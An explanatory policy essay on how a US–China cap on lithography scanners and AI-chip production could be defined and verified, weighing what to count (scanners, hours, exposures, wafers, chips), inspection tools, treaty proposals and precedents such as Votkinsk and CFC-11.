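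The conversion stalled, and in March 2003 the two governments agreed to shut the reactors instead. The United States would pay for coal or other fossil-fuel plants to replace them, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Agree to Plutonium Reactor Shutdown*. Because of the delay, the reactors made more plutonium than planned. Under the 1997 agreement, the store was expected to receive between 4.5 and 9 tonnes, but the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Plutonium from last Russian production reactors* (2008) gives a total of 18 tonnes since 1994, citing an unnamed source. This does not suggest cheating, because the United States had estimated that the three reactors could make 1.5 tonnes a year, or 9 tonnes over the six years to 2000 and 19.5 tonnes over the 13 years to 2007.

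The White House said the agreement placed "a cap" on both countries' stockpiles of weapon-grade plutonium. The cap was a ban on additions to the weapons stock rather than a maximum in tonnes. Inspectors could therefore check that the known reactors were adding nothing to the stock, and they did not need to learn how much plutonium either country already had. Negotiators could similarly freeze the number of lithography scanners by banning new deliveries, which would make any new machine a violation. Neither side would have to prove its starting total, but each would have to accept whatever number the other already had.

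## Chip lithography: what a US–China production cap would have to count

The United States and China have no agreement that limits scanners or chip production. If they wanted one, they would first have to decide what to count. The options depend on how scanners turn blank silicon into chips.

### How a scanner prints a chip

A chip factory, or *fab*, builds chips in layers on a *wafer*, a thin disc of silicon. The steps for each layer are in ASML's *Strategic report*, part of the 2025 annual report of the Dutch company that makes most of the world's scanners:

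1. Machines coat the wafer with a new material and then with a light-sensitive film.
2. The scanner shines light through a *mask*, a plate that carries the pattern for that layer, and shrinks the pattern onto a small area of the wafer. It then shifts the wafer and prints the pattern again, until it has covered the disc.
3. Other machines develop the film and etch away the unprotected material, which leaves the circuit pattern behind.

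The wafer then goes back through a scanner for the next layer, with a different mask. Finishing a wafer can take hundreds of steps and up to six months. Each pass through a scanner is one *wafer exposure*.

The smallest feature a scanner can print depends on its light and its optics:

Smallest feature = k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture describes how well the optics gather and focus light, and k₁ accounts for the rest of the process. The most advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners, called immersion scanners, use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (nm) and hold a film of water under the lens to raise the aperture to about 1.35. With a k₁ of 0.3, they can print features of about 43 nm. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners use 13.5 nm light and can print features of about 12 nm with an aperture of 0.33 and the same k₁.

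A fab without EUV can make finer patterns by printing a layer in several passes, a technique called *multipatterning*. If a design has lines packed twice as tightly as the scanner can print, the fab makes two masks, each with every second line, and prints one set between the other. Each extra pass takes scanner time and adds a chance of misalignment, which lowers the *yield* (the share of chips on the wafer that work).

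Immersion DUV machines can make chips of the "7 nm" generation in this way, according to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. ("7 nm" is a label and does not measure any one feature.) The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC did so commercially in 2018. China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, has been trying to reach the next generation, 5 nm, without EUV, but apparently too few of those chips work.

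The number of exposures per wafer therefore depends on a fab's equipment. A fab with EUV might print a chip with 60 layers, 15 of them very fine, in 60 exposures, one per layer. A fab with only DUV might need three exposures for each fine layer, or 90 in total.

### Who makes and holds the machines

ASML is the only company that makes EUV scanners. According to ASML's *Financial performance*, it sold 44 in 2024 and 48 in 2025, while its sales of DUV machines fell from 374 to 279. Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* reports that 131 of the DUV machines shipped in 2025 were immersion scanners. DUV, the older technology, still prints most of the layers on every advanced chip, so a cap on EUV scanners alone would miss most of the printing.

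The fleet is growing quickly. ASML sold 153 new lithography machines in the first half of 2026 (ASML (2026)). It planned to raise its capacity for standard EUV machines from about 65 in 2026 to 85 in 2027 (LaPedus, *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production*). By October it was considering a further 30% increase in 2028, while customers kept raising their forecasts (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*). About 95% of the machines ASML has sold in the past 30 years are still in use, some with a second owner.

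China has no commercial EUV scanners, because export controls have blocked sales since 2019. It imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024. In July 2026 it was starting to produce its own immersion scanners (Li 2026, *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*). The target is five machines a year, while ASML ships about 130 (James 2026, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*).

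A month before those reports, the AI Futures Project forecast that China would not have domestic machines in large-scale 7 nm production until the mid-2030s, with EUV following towards 2040. The July news is consistent with this forecast, because a first production run falls far short of processing thousands of wafers a day with a good yield. ASML took more than a decade to get from its first EUV demonstration machines to commercial production.

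China's EUV work is at an earlier stage. In 2025 a government project built a prototype, reportedly with parts from old ASML machines, that could produce some EUV light but no working chips. In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, unveiled an EUV light source whose parts were claimed to be 90% Chinese. Its output was 15 watts, and mass production was three to five years away, according to *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026). Experts quoted in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can develop a viable EUV machine within ten years. ASML's chief executive, who has an obvious interest in downplaying his Chinese competitors, has called their progress insignificant, according to *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (Caixin, 2026).

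Most leading-edge wafers come from neither the US nor China. TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, the processors that do the computing, mainly in Taiwan. If a cap covered only fabs on US and Chinese soil, American companies could still order as many chips as they liked from Taiwan. The cap would constrain China much more tightly, because the US restricts which AI chips China can buy, leaving it more dependent on its own fabs.

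Negotiators could instead count chips by the company that orders them or the country that installs them. They would then need access to fabs in Taiwan, and probably to memory factories in South Korea. China claims Taiwan as its own territory, so even wording such an arrangement would be difficult.

### Five things a cap could count

The parties could set the limit at any point between the machine and the finished chip.

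| Unit | What it measures well | What it misses | Lawful activity it also limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanners | Long-term capacity | Speed, upgrades and hours of use | Nearly all chipmaking, including for cars and phones |
| Scanner hours | How much the machines run | Wafers printed per hour, and idle capacity | Calibration and trial runs |
| Wafer exposures | Printing work done, including extra passes | How many exposures each wafer needed | Test wafers and layers printed again after a mistake |
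| Finished wafers | A fab's output | Yield, type of chip and half-finished wafers | Phone, car and memory chips |
| AI chips | The product the parties worry about | Differences in power between chips, and AI work done on other chips | AI chips for medicine, science and existing services |

A cap could count scanners, which are large and stay in one place for years, so inspectors could number them and check that they are still there. A limit on scanners would also limit breakout, because a state that left the agreement could not quickly obtain more. But two states with equal numbers of scanners could have very different output. ASML's current standard EUV machine prints up to 220 wafers an hour, against about 160 for the previous model, and the company upgrades machines inside its customers' fabs. If upgrades made 100 scanners 10% faster, the owner would gain the equivalent of ten machines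 without adding to the count. The parties would need to rate each model's output, as the negotiators of the Iran deal did for centrifuges, and revise the rating after every upgrade.

**Scanner hours.** A cap on hours would let a fab keep spare machines for repairs without using up its allowance. But the amount of work done in an hour varies by machine. ASML's newest EUV machine, with an aperture of 0.55, prints only 175 wafers an hour, but one pass on it can replace two or three on an older machine. A cap on hours also leaves the idle machines in place, available for a breakout.

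Inspectors could compare the logged hours with the fab's electricity use. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites a proposal to monitor a fab's electricity use to verify that it has shut down. That check works for a closed fab, which should not be drawing the power needed for production, but not for one operating lawfully under a cap.

**Wafer exposures** are the unit that most closely follows the scanner's actual work, and each machine could keep a running count of them. But an equal cap on exposures would favor a country with EUV. With an allowance of 9 million exposures a year, it could make 150,000 wafers of the 60-layer chip described earlier, while a country with only DUV could make 100,000. China would probably object. A fab could also make more wafers under the same allowance by finding a process that needs fewer exposures.

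**Finished wafers.** Wafers leave a fab through a few exits, so inspectors could count them much as American inspectors counted missiles at Votkinsk. Equal output would use up the same allowance on both sides, whichever scanners their fabs had. But a wafer count would not distinguish a wafer holding a few dozen large AI chips from one holding several hundred small phone chips. It would also miss unfinished wafers. If a fab finishes 10,000 wafers a month and each takes six months, about 60,000 are in progress at any time. A state that left the agreement could complete them all within six months, so negotiators might want a separate limit on work in progress.

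**AI chips.** A cap on AI chips would not restrict the phone and car industries, and it comes closest to what the parties want to limit. If it counted each chip as one, manufacturers would respond by making each chip more powerful. The parties could avoid this by counting in *H100-equivalents*, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power, so that a chip twice as powerful as an H100 would count as two. They would also need a rule for rejects, because an operator could report good chips as faulty and sell them later. One solution is to count every chip, including rejects, until an inspector has seen it destroyed.

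Each count has its own measurement error, which affects how large a violation inspectors could detect.

### One machine, many products

The same problem affects all five units. One scanner can print phone chips in the morning and AI chips in the afternoon if the operator changes the mask and some settings. The machine and the blank wafers can stay the same.

If the parties count scanners, hours, exposures or wafers, they must either limit the whole chip industry or accept that the count is a poor measure of AI chip production. For example, a fab could stay within its wafer quota and still switch 10,000 wafers from phone chips to AI chips. If each of those wafers held 50 working AI chips, the switch would produce 500,000 more AI chips without changing the wafer count. Counting AI chips directly would avoid this problem, but inspectors would need to be able to tell them from other chips.

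It looks possible to tell finished AI chips from other chips. Today's AI chips have specialised circuits for multiplying matrices and large amounts of *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM), stacks of fast memory beside the processor, a combination that phone chips lack. The HBM is the clearest sign of an AI chip, but workers add it during *packaging*, after the logic wafer has left the scanner, so an inspector who watched only the lithography would not see it. A packaging plant might be a better place to count, and very few plants do this work. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report that TSMC dominates advanced packaging for AI chips and that only three companies make HBM.

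Manufacturers could also change their designs to avoid the cap. If the definition of an AI chip depended on the amount of memory, a company could design a chip just below the threshold and install twice as many. Negotiators would need a way to update the definition without reopening the agreement.

Masks offer another way to tell products apart, because each chip design needs its own full set. If every permitted mask had to carry a tag, one untagged mask in a scanner would be a violation, whatever the fab had printed that year. Inspectors could also count the exposures made for each product. But a set of masks contains the complete layout of a chip, which is one of a chip company's most valuable secrets. Inspectors might therefore need a way to confirm that a mask was for a phone chip without learning the design.

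### Existing proposals for chip caps

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that considers advanced AI an extinction risk. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty led by the United States and China. Its main limits apply to the amount of computation used to train AI systems, but Article VI covers chip production:

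- A technical body monitors new AI chips from fabrication, through testing and packaging, to installation in a declared data centre.
- Wherever monitoring is not feasible, production of AI chips stops.
- An executive council, whose first members are the United States and China, may limit the total number of AI chips made each year.
- Any sale of equipment for making AI chips needs the agreement of the whole council.

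The limit is meant to prevent breakout, in which a state stockpiles chips and then leaves the agreement. It would allow only enough chips to replace old ones and modestly expand approved uses. The rules for equipment are stricter than those for chips because an AI chip is useful for only a few years, while a factory can keep making chips for many.

The article leaves the methods for monitoring the annual total, and the definitions of an AI chip and an AI chip factory, to an annex that nobody has written. The drafters cite the inspectors at the INF Treaty's factory gates as a precedent but accept that chips are harder to verify, because it is difficult to judge from the outside what a chip can do. They also argue that AI chips are easy to tell from phone chips. Both claims can be true if inspectors may look inside the package or examine the design, which the annex would have to allow.

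The second provision in the list is the most useful for verification, because it makes any unmonitored production of AI chips a violation, whatever the national total. If monitoring and preventing smuggling both proved infeasible, the drafters' fallback is to ban new AI chips altogether. Inspectors would still have to visit working fabs to check that they weren't making AI chips.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), an earlier MIRI study, considers fab inspection as a way to establish where AI chips are. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors first locate the chips, either by visiting data centres or by monitoring the fabs that make them, and then track them with cameras or with devices built into the chips. They prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because so few companies make the chips. Their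 purpose was to ensure that no chip went missing, which is a zero baseline. The same count at the fab would also give the annual total that a cap needs, if inspectors saw every chip.

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements, including both of MIRI's. They found production caps in two: the MIRI draft treaty and a 2025 plan by Al Ramiah and colleagues. They found fab inspections in three others, including Scher and Thiergart's study. None of the eight has both, although the two with caps include some tracking of chip production. No proposal in the group sets a numerical limit on a fab's output and also describes the inspections that would check it.

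Koopmanschap and Barten think new production is one of the easier parts of an AI agreement to control. Only a handful of fabs, packaging plants and memory makers matter, and the parties could halt production if monitoring failed. They also think a fab for the most advanced AI chips is currently too large and complex to build in secret. If they are right, inspectors under a chip cap would have an advantage over the IAEA, which failed to find several secret nuclear facilities.

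The existing stock is less certain. Of an estimated 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China, and the remaining 3.4 million had smaller or unknown owners. Inspectors would not need these figures to verify a cap on new production, but each government would want to know what the other already had before agreeing to equal limits. The US government similarly never knew how much uranium Russia had left.

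### Why chips are a hard case

Political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe give a more general reason for doubt in *Dual Use Deception* (2023). They sort technologies by how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use and by how widely each technology has spread through the economy and the armed forces.

If a technology's different uses look alike, inspectors need close access to tell them apart. The host can grant that access without revealing much else if the technology is confined to a few sites, but if it is widespread, the same access may expose industrial and military secrets unrelated to the agreement.

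| | Confined to a few sectors | Used throughout the economy |
|---|---|---|
| Uses hard to tell apart | Nuclear technology | Chips |
| Consequence | Close inspection is necessary, and a state can afford to allow it | Close inspection is necessary but may reveal too much |

Vaynman and Volpe find that states rarely reach agreements on technologies that are widely used and whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. Nuclear safeguards might therefore be a misleading model for a cap on chip production. Argentina and Brazil could open their enrichment plants to each other partly because those plants had little to do with the rest of their industry, whereas chips are used in phones, cars, power grids and missiles.

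A good reply is to control the scanners instead of the chips. Scanners print chips for the whole economy, but they are in a limited number of large factories. Centrifuges also have uses that are hard to tell apart but are found at few sites. ASML's sales records would give inspectors an independent list of nearly all the advanced scanners, whereas the count of Iranian centrifuges started from Iran's own declaration.

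The machines also need constant maintenance. An EUV scanner has more than 100,000 components. In the first half of 2026, ASML earned €5.25 billion, or 29% of its sales, from servicing and upgrading machines it had already sold. A hidden scanner would need spare parts and specialists, and orders for either could reveal it. American legislators see this dependence as leverage. The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would ban the servicing of machines that Chinese fabs already have, according to James.

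The reply is strong for EUV and weaker for DUV. Chinese engineers have taken older machines apart to copy the components, and the buyers of second-hand parts for the EUV prototype used networks of intermediary companies to hide their identities. Scanners that China builds itself will not appear in ASML's records or depend on Dutch engineers. At five machines a year this is a small problem, but it would grow during a long agreement. Ansari similarly argues that chipmaking as a whole may be less concentrated by the time monitoring devices built into chips are in wide use, because they could take up to four years to develop and another four to spread.

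Moving the count to scanners also does not protect the secrets inside a fab. An inspector who checks a scanner's speed and workload may learn how well the owner's process works, and that process may also make chips for the owner's armed forces. Vaynman and Volpe's objection is therefore weaker against counting scanners than against measuring what they do. A simple count of scanners is the easiest of the five to accept but reveals the least about AI.

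### The politics in late 2026

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for incidents, but they did not agree to cap chips or scanners. The US government also rejects global governance of AI. A cap between two countries would not need a global institution, but it would need Chinese inspectors, or at least Chinese instruments, in American fabs. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their treaty does not exist. Meanwhile, the United States is trying to limit Chinese chipmaking through export controls, which do not require China's consent or limit American production.

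Officials could still use the dialogue for some of the preparatory work. They could discuss how to define an AI chip, or test a method for counting wafers at one fab on each side, without committing their governments to a limit.

### Better algorithms and the same chips

Two countries could stay within a perfectly verified cap on chips and keep building much more capable AI systems. On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to recent growth in AI capabilities. Most of the models Anthropic released in 2026 used less computation in training than outsiders had estimated.

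Kaplan also wrote that computing power is still "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers need chips to test new algorithms, and companies need them to run their systems for many users. A cap could therefore slow progress, but nobody could infer AI capability from the number of chips. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict AI research, which would be much harder to inspect than a fab.

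Algorithmic progress would also make the cap harder to verify over time, because inspectors would have to detect smaller and smaller surpluses. The IAEA's significant quantity does not shrink in this way. Suppose better methods halve the number of chips needed for a given task every year, and the parties have agreed that a hidden surplus of 100,000 chips would be too small to matter. After three years, those chips could do as much as 800,000 could at signing, so inspectors would have to detect a surplus as small as 12,500 to keep the original level of protection.

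## A lithography cap worked through with numbers

Suppose the United States and China agree that each will print at most 100,000 wafers of AI chips a year. This is an invented cap with round numbers. Each wafer has room for 60 chips, and 60% of them work, so each side may make 3.6 million working chips a year:

100,000 × 60 × 0.6 = 3,600,000

That is a little under a fifth of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI estimated to exist worldwide.

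| Input | Value in the example | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Cap | 100,000 AI wafers a year for each side | Invented |
| Chips per wafer | 60 | About what fits on a 300 mm wafer if each chip measures 850 mm², close to the largest a standard scanner can print in one step |
| Yield | 60% | Invented |
| Speed of an EUV scanner | 160 wafers an hour | Published figure for an older ASML model |
| Machine use | 80% of all hours | Invented, and probably high |
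| EUV exposures per wafer | 20 | Invented; DUV machines print the other layers |

The speed comes from the journalist Paul van Gerven. The nearest published figure for machine use is for ASML's newest type of EUV scanner, which was available 84% of the time in September 2026, according to 凤凰网's *ASML：High NA EUV累计曝光超135万片晶圆，10台客户系统投运* (2026). An available machine is not always printing, though. In 2022 the best standard EUV scanner averaged about 2,900 wafers a day over one week, or 76% of what it could have printed running non-stop at 160 an hour.

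### Tagging every scanner

Inspectors could start by tagging every scanner each side declares. An untagged scanner would then be a violation wherever they found it, as an untagged missile would be in Fetter and Garwin's scheme. The tag would have to go on a part the owner cannot easily replace, such as the main frame, because engineers swap other modules during repairs and upgrades.

Inspectors could check the list against ASML's sales records, but they would need to tag China's own scanners as those left the factory.

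Even a complete register of scanners would not limit the number of AI wafers. One EUV scanner can process:

160 wafers an hour × 8,760 hours × 0.8 ÷ 20 exposures ≈ 56,000 wafers a year

Two scanners could therefore print the entire quota. The 48 EUV scanners that ASML sold in 2025 could process 2.7 million such wafers a year, 27 times the cap. Chipmakers need this many scanners because they also make phone chips, memory and many other chips.

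A tag also stays the same when the machine gets faster. Tom's Hardware's *ASML delivers 3rd generation EUV chipmaking tool for 2nm and beyond* reports that the newer model could initially process 195 wafers an hour, and that a later upgrade would raise this to 220. In our example, that upgrade adds almost 8,800 AI wafers, or about 315,000 working chips, per scanner each year.

The result is similar for a country that has only DUV machines. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Fi* describes an immersion scanner that prints 330 wafers an hour and is used for both advanced and older kinds of chip. If each AI wafer needs 90 passes, as in the earlier DUV example, four of these scanners could print the quota.

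### Estimating output from machine use

Inspectors could instead estimate how many AI wafers the scanners printed. Suppose they believe a scanner ran 80% of the time when it ran 85%. They would miss about 3,500 wafers a year (160 × 8,760 × 0.05 ÷ 20). At 36 working chips per wafer, that is about 126,000 chips.

An operator can hide chips without printing extra wafers by underreporting its yield. If it prints 100,000 wafers and reports a yield of 55% instead of 60%, it can keep 300,000 working chips out of the accounts.

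| Error | AI wafers hidden | Working chips hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Five points of use on one scanner | 3,500 | 126,000 |
| Five points on each of 50 scanners, with independent errors | 25,000 | 890,000 |
| Five points on each of 50 scanners, all in the same direction | 175,000 | 6.3 million |
| Five points of yield across the whole cap | 0 | 300,000 |

A mixed fleet of 50 scanners is very hard to verify this way. Independent errors partly cancel, so their total grows with the square root of the number of machines, but it still comes to a quarter of the cap. If the method is biased, such as by misreading every machine's power use by the same amount, the error is larger than the cap. Inspectors at reprocessing plants also face an error that grows with the flow, but the problem is worse for lithography because the cap covers only one of the products in the flow.

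### Counting wafers or counting chips

The operator may make 100,000 wafers, and inspectors can count them directly without estimating how long the scanners ran or how many chips work.

The drawback is that the permitted number of chips can grow. If the yield rises from 60% to 80%, the same 100,000 wafers produce 4.8 million working chips without anyone breaking the agreement. The parties could accept this, or they could lower the wafer quota as yields improve. To lower it fairly, they would have to know the yield, which chipmakers prefer to keep secret.

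If the parties limit finished chips instead, inspectors can account for every position on every wafer, including the rejects:

Positions printed = tagged working chips + rejects destroyed under inspection + chips still in progress

Once all the chips from 100,000 wafers are finished, the 6 million positions should correspond to 3.6 million tagged chips and 2.4 million destroyed rejects. If the operator has destroyed only 2.1 million rejects, it has to explain the other 300,000. Inspectors no longer have to rely on the reported yield, because the operator must destroy any good chip it calls a reject. The expected loss is zero, as it is for fuel assemblies. However, somebody has to supervise the destruction of millions of chips.

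Each working chip would then carry a tag. In Baker's outline of an accounting system for AI chips, states report each chip's identifier and location. Inspectors choose identifiers at random and ask to see those chips. They also count the chips in server rooms and check the identifiers of some they pick there, to find any that the owner left off the list. Ansari thinks a registry of this kind needs engineering work but no fundamental research. Tiny manufacturing differences make each chip respond slightly differently, which could make the tags hard to copy, though this technique needs more work on security.

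Random checks are efficient if the illegal chips are mixed with lawful ones. If a state put 100,000 untagged chips into data centres that also held 3.6 million tagged ones, inspectors who checked about 85 chips at random would have a 90% chance of finding at least one without a tag. Baker calculated that if 100,000 illegal chips were in a stock of 2.5 billion, inspectors would have to check 58,000 to have the same chance of finding at least one.

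The parties could count both wafers at the fab and chips at the packaging plant. To hide output, an operator would then have to falsify two sets of records, often at two different companies.

### Logs, masks and doors

A wafer count is useful only if the operator cannot leave wafers out of it. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists two things that fab inspections could check: that a fab makes no more than a maximum number of chips, and that it makes only authorised designs.

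| Tool | What it would show | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident machine logs | How many exposures each scanner made, and when | Work on a scanner that is not on the list |
| Mask records | Which design each exposure printed | An undeclared copy of a mask |
| Seals on idle scanners | That nobody has used the machine | Anything about machines in use |
| Cameras at the scanners | Deliveries of wafers with no matching log entry | What is on the wafers |
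| Portals at fab exits | Wafers leaving without a record | Wafers that stay inside |
| Checks on materials and spare parts | Signs of a scanner at an undeclared site | A small excess at a declared fab |
| Short-notice visits | Unlogged wafers in the building that day | Wafers that staff move before inspectors get in |

**Machine logs.** Exposure counts already exist. 凤凰网 reports that ASML's newest EUV scanners had exposed more than 1.35 million wafers by September 2026. An inspector would need a log that the owner cannot edit undetected. Each entry could include a short code calculated from the entry before it, so that the codes would no longer match if anyone deleted or altered an entry. The operator could still try to bypass the counter. Ansari argues that equipment for verifying AI agreements should aim to reveal tampering, as IAEA safeguards do, because making tampering impossible is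 too high a standard. Baker suggests that inspectors could also put instruments on the machines' power supply as a rough check on the log.

**Mask records.** Each AI wafer in our example is printed with 20 EUV masks, normally once each, so the log contains 20 nearly equal counts. Later layers may have slightly lower counts because the fab scraps some damaged wafers. A single high count might mean that staff reprinted that layer. To hide 5,000 wafers, the operator would have to reduce all 20 counts and those on the DUV machines, or use a second, undeclared set of masks.

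The parties could make this easier by naming three scanners in each country as the only ones allowed to print AI chips. In a country with 50 EUV scanners, the other 47 would each have a baseline of zero, so one AI mask in any of them would be a violation. Inspectors would need only a yes-or-no answer about each mask in those 47 machines, much like the go/no-go measurement at enrichment plants, and not an exact count of what the machines print. The fab's owner could help provide these answers, since chipmakers see a good deal of their customers' designs, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026). But the owner is also being inspected, so inspectors would want to check some of its answers themselves.

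**Seals and cameras.** A scanner with an intact seal has made no wafers, so it adds nothing to the uncertainty. Few companies would leave such expensive machines idle, so seals would be most useful during long repairs or after a quota cut. Cameras could film wafers entering each working scanner. Wafers travel in closed carriers that usually hold 25, so a camera could record an unlogged delivery without showing the pattern on any wafer.

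**Portals.** The full quota of 100,000 wafers fills 4,000 carriers, or about 11 a day, which is a manageable number to check. Scher and colleagues point out that the INF Treaty's gate inspectors stayed outside the plant, which would appeal to a chipmaker with secrets to protect. But a missile stage needs a large truck, while a wafer carrier holding about 900 working chips fits in the back of a car, so inspectors at a fab would also have to check small packages.

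They would also have to decide where the fab ends. In *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024) describe two fabs of the Chinese chipmaker SMIC joined by an automated overhead track. US export rules restricted one building but let the other import equipment for older kinds of chip. Patel and colleagues, who favour tighter export controls, argue that the pair works as a single factory. They infer from the layout and the obvious incentive that wafers move between the buildings. Under a cap, inspectors would not need to settle whether this is right if they drew the portal's perimeter around both buildings.

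**Materials and spare parts.** Inspectors could compare a fab's purchases of *resist*, the light-sensitive film, with the number of exposures it declares. But at a fab with 50 EUV scanners, AI wafers account for only 2 million of about 56 million exposures a year. A 1% error in the resist figure would hide 560,000 exposures, enough for 28,000 AI wafers. Purchases would reveal more at an address with no declared scanner, where even one delivery of EUV resist or scanner parts would be hard to explain.

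**Short-notice visits.** Chipmaking is slow, so unlogged wafers stay in the fab long enough for inspectors to find them. If a wafer takes six months to finish, an operator that makes 5,000 unlogged wafers a year has about 2,500 in the building at any time. These fill 100 carriers, and lawful AI wafers fill another 2,000. Inspectors who open 47 of these carriers at random and compare the wafers with the log have a 90% chance of finding at least one unlogged wafer in a single visit. If the unlogged wafers could also be among 18,000 carriers of other products, inspectors need to open about 460 carriers for the same chance.

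This depends on a rule that the operator must log every wafer, and on speed. Staff with a day's warning could move 100 carriers to another building, so inspectors would want cameras or a portal in place before they announced themselves.

### Is there a counterpart to swipe samples?

Baker sees no obvious AI counterpart to environmental sampling. A swipe could not reveal excess production at a fab that lawfully makes AI chips, for the same reason it cannot at an enrichment plant.

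A small sample could still be useful where the permitted amount is zero. If a fab has declared that it prints only phone chips, a fragment of an AI chip in its scrap bin contradicts the declaration, as does an AI chip for sale without a valid tag. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests independent teardowns, in which engineers take a finished chip apart to learn what it can do. A teardown might also help identify the factory, but it would not show how many such chips the factory had made.

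### Undeclared fabs

Suppose one side makes 80,000 AI wafers at its declared fabs and another 10,000 at a secret one. Its total of 90,000 is within the cap, so the secret fab is a violation only if the agreement requires both sides to declare every fab able to print AI chips. Under that rule, the undeclared fab is a violation once it is able to print them, even if it has not yet made any wafers.

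The duty to declare would need to cover fabs that could print AI chips as well as those that do. Otherwise, an owner could say that a fab was for car chips and that nobody had decided what else to make there.

Baker suggests using satellites, suppliers' sales records, and on-demand inspections of suspicious sites to look for secret fabs. Koopmanschap and Barten think secret fabs for frontier chips are infeasible today but expect them to become easier to build if dangerous AI systems come to need fewer or simpler chips. Satellite images have already shown new Chinese fabs beside ones under US restrictions, according to Patel and colleagues, but such images do not show which machines are inside. Patel and colleagues also warn that a buyer can have equipment delivered to a warehouse and later move it to any fab, so inspectors would need to track each scanner from the factory to its final location.

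A single missing machine could matter a great deal, because one EUV scanner can print more than half the annual quota. In June 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told ASML that the US government believed an EUV scanner could be operating in China. The company denied ever shipping one there, according to *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026). ASML argued that nobody could secretly move and run a machine the size of a school bus that weighs about 180 tonnes and needs constant servicing. US officials have published no evidence, and ASML cannot easily prove that no scanner is there.

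ASML's argument is fairly convincing for a complete, working machine but less so for parts, which are easier to move. Under a tagging agreement, the United States could ask to see every EUV scanner on the register and find out whether one was missing. It could also ask to inspect a suspected site in China. It has neither right today, so the accusation remains unresolved.

### CFC-11 and an independent check on the total

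Environmental scientists once detected hidden production of CFC-11 without inspecting any factory. Manufacturers used the gas, which damages the ozone layer, to make insulating foam. Under the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments had agreed to end its production worldwide by 2010, and they were reporting almost none.

The gas spreads through the whole atmosphere, so scientists can estimate total emissions from air samples:

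Emissions = change in the amount in the air + amount that breaks down naturally

*An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka et al., 2018) found that the amount of CFC-11 in the air fell only about half as fast after 2012 as in the previous decade. The paper calculated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%, and concluded that someone was probably making the gas again.

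*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby et al., 2019) used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to locate part of the source. Emissions from eastern mainland China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. The increase came mainly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei and accounted for at least 40 to 60% of the global rise.

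Although the production limit was zero, old foam and refrigerators were still lawfully leaking tens of thousands of tonnes a year. The scientists therefore had to detect an excess above a lawful background, as inspectors would under a chip cap. They could do it because they could measure the total in the air, without depending on anyone's declaration. Even with that total, the excess was a quarter of the normal emissions, and the first study appeared about six years after the rise began.

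Chips do not mix into the air, and nothing else gives an equally complete total. Three partial substitutes are available.

The most promising check is to count high-bandwidth memory, because only three companies make it. Suppose each chip uses eight stacks, so 3.6 million chips need 28.8 million. If the memory makers had delivered 31.2 million stacks to one side, the extra 2.4 million would be enough for 300,000 undeclared chips. The owner might reply that the stacks were faulty or in storage, and inspectors could ask to see them. This check would weaken as China made more of its own memory.

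Ownership records are less complete. Epoch AI did not trace 4.5 million frontier AI chips to an owning company. That is more than one side's annual quota, so these records would not be enough to confirm that a country had stayed under it.

Data centres also need power and cooling equipment, which satellites can see. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect sites above 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100-class chips, but might miss smaller ones. A hidden stock of 300,000 such chips would need about 300 megawatts. It would be conspicuous at a single site, but might escape notice if spread over 60 sites of about 5 megawatts each.

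### Choosing the tolerated margin

No combination of these tools would give an exact count, so the parties would have to decide how much uncertainty to accept. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) compares this choice with the 1963 talks on a complete ban on nuclear tests. Instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government should tolerate, and that neither came from a technical expert. The two sides also disagreed about other matters, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests.

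Daley asks how large a violation inspectors must be able to detect, how likely detection must be, and how quickly it must come. He is writing about limits on training large AI systems, but his questions apply equally to chips.

In our example, a tolerated excess of 5% means 5,000 wafers, or 180,000 working chips. The largest AI training clusters had about 100,000 processors in October 2024, according to Patel and colleagues, so these chips would have filled almost two of them.

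The table uses the same rule as for reprocessing plants. For a 95% chance of detection and a 5% chance of a false alarm, the excess must be 3.29 times the standard error of the count.

| Tolerated excess | Wafers | Working chips | Largest acceptable error in the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 36,000 | 300 wafers |
| 5% | 5,000 | 180,000 | 1,520 wafers |
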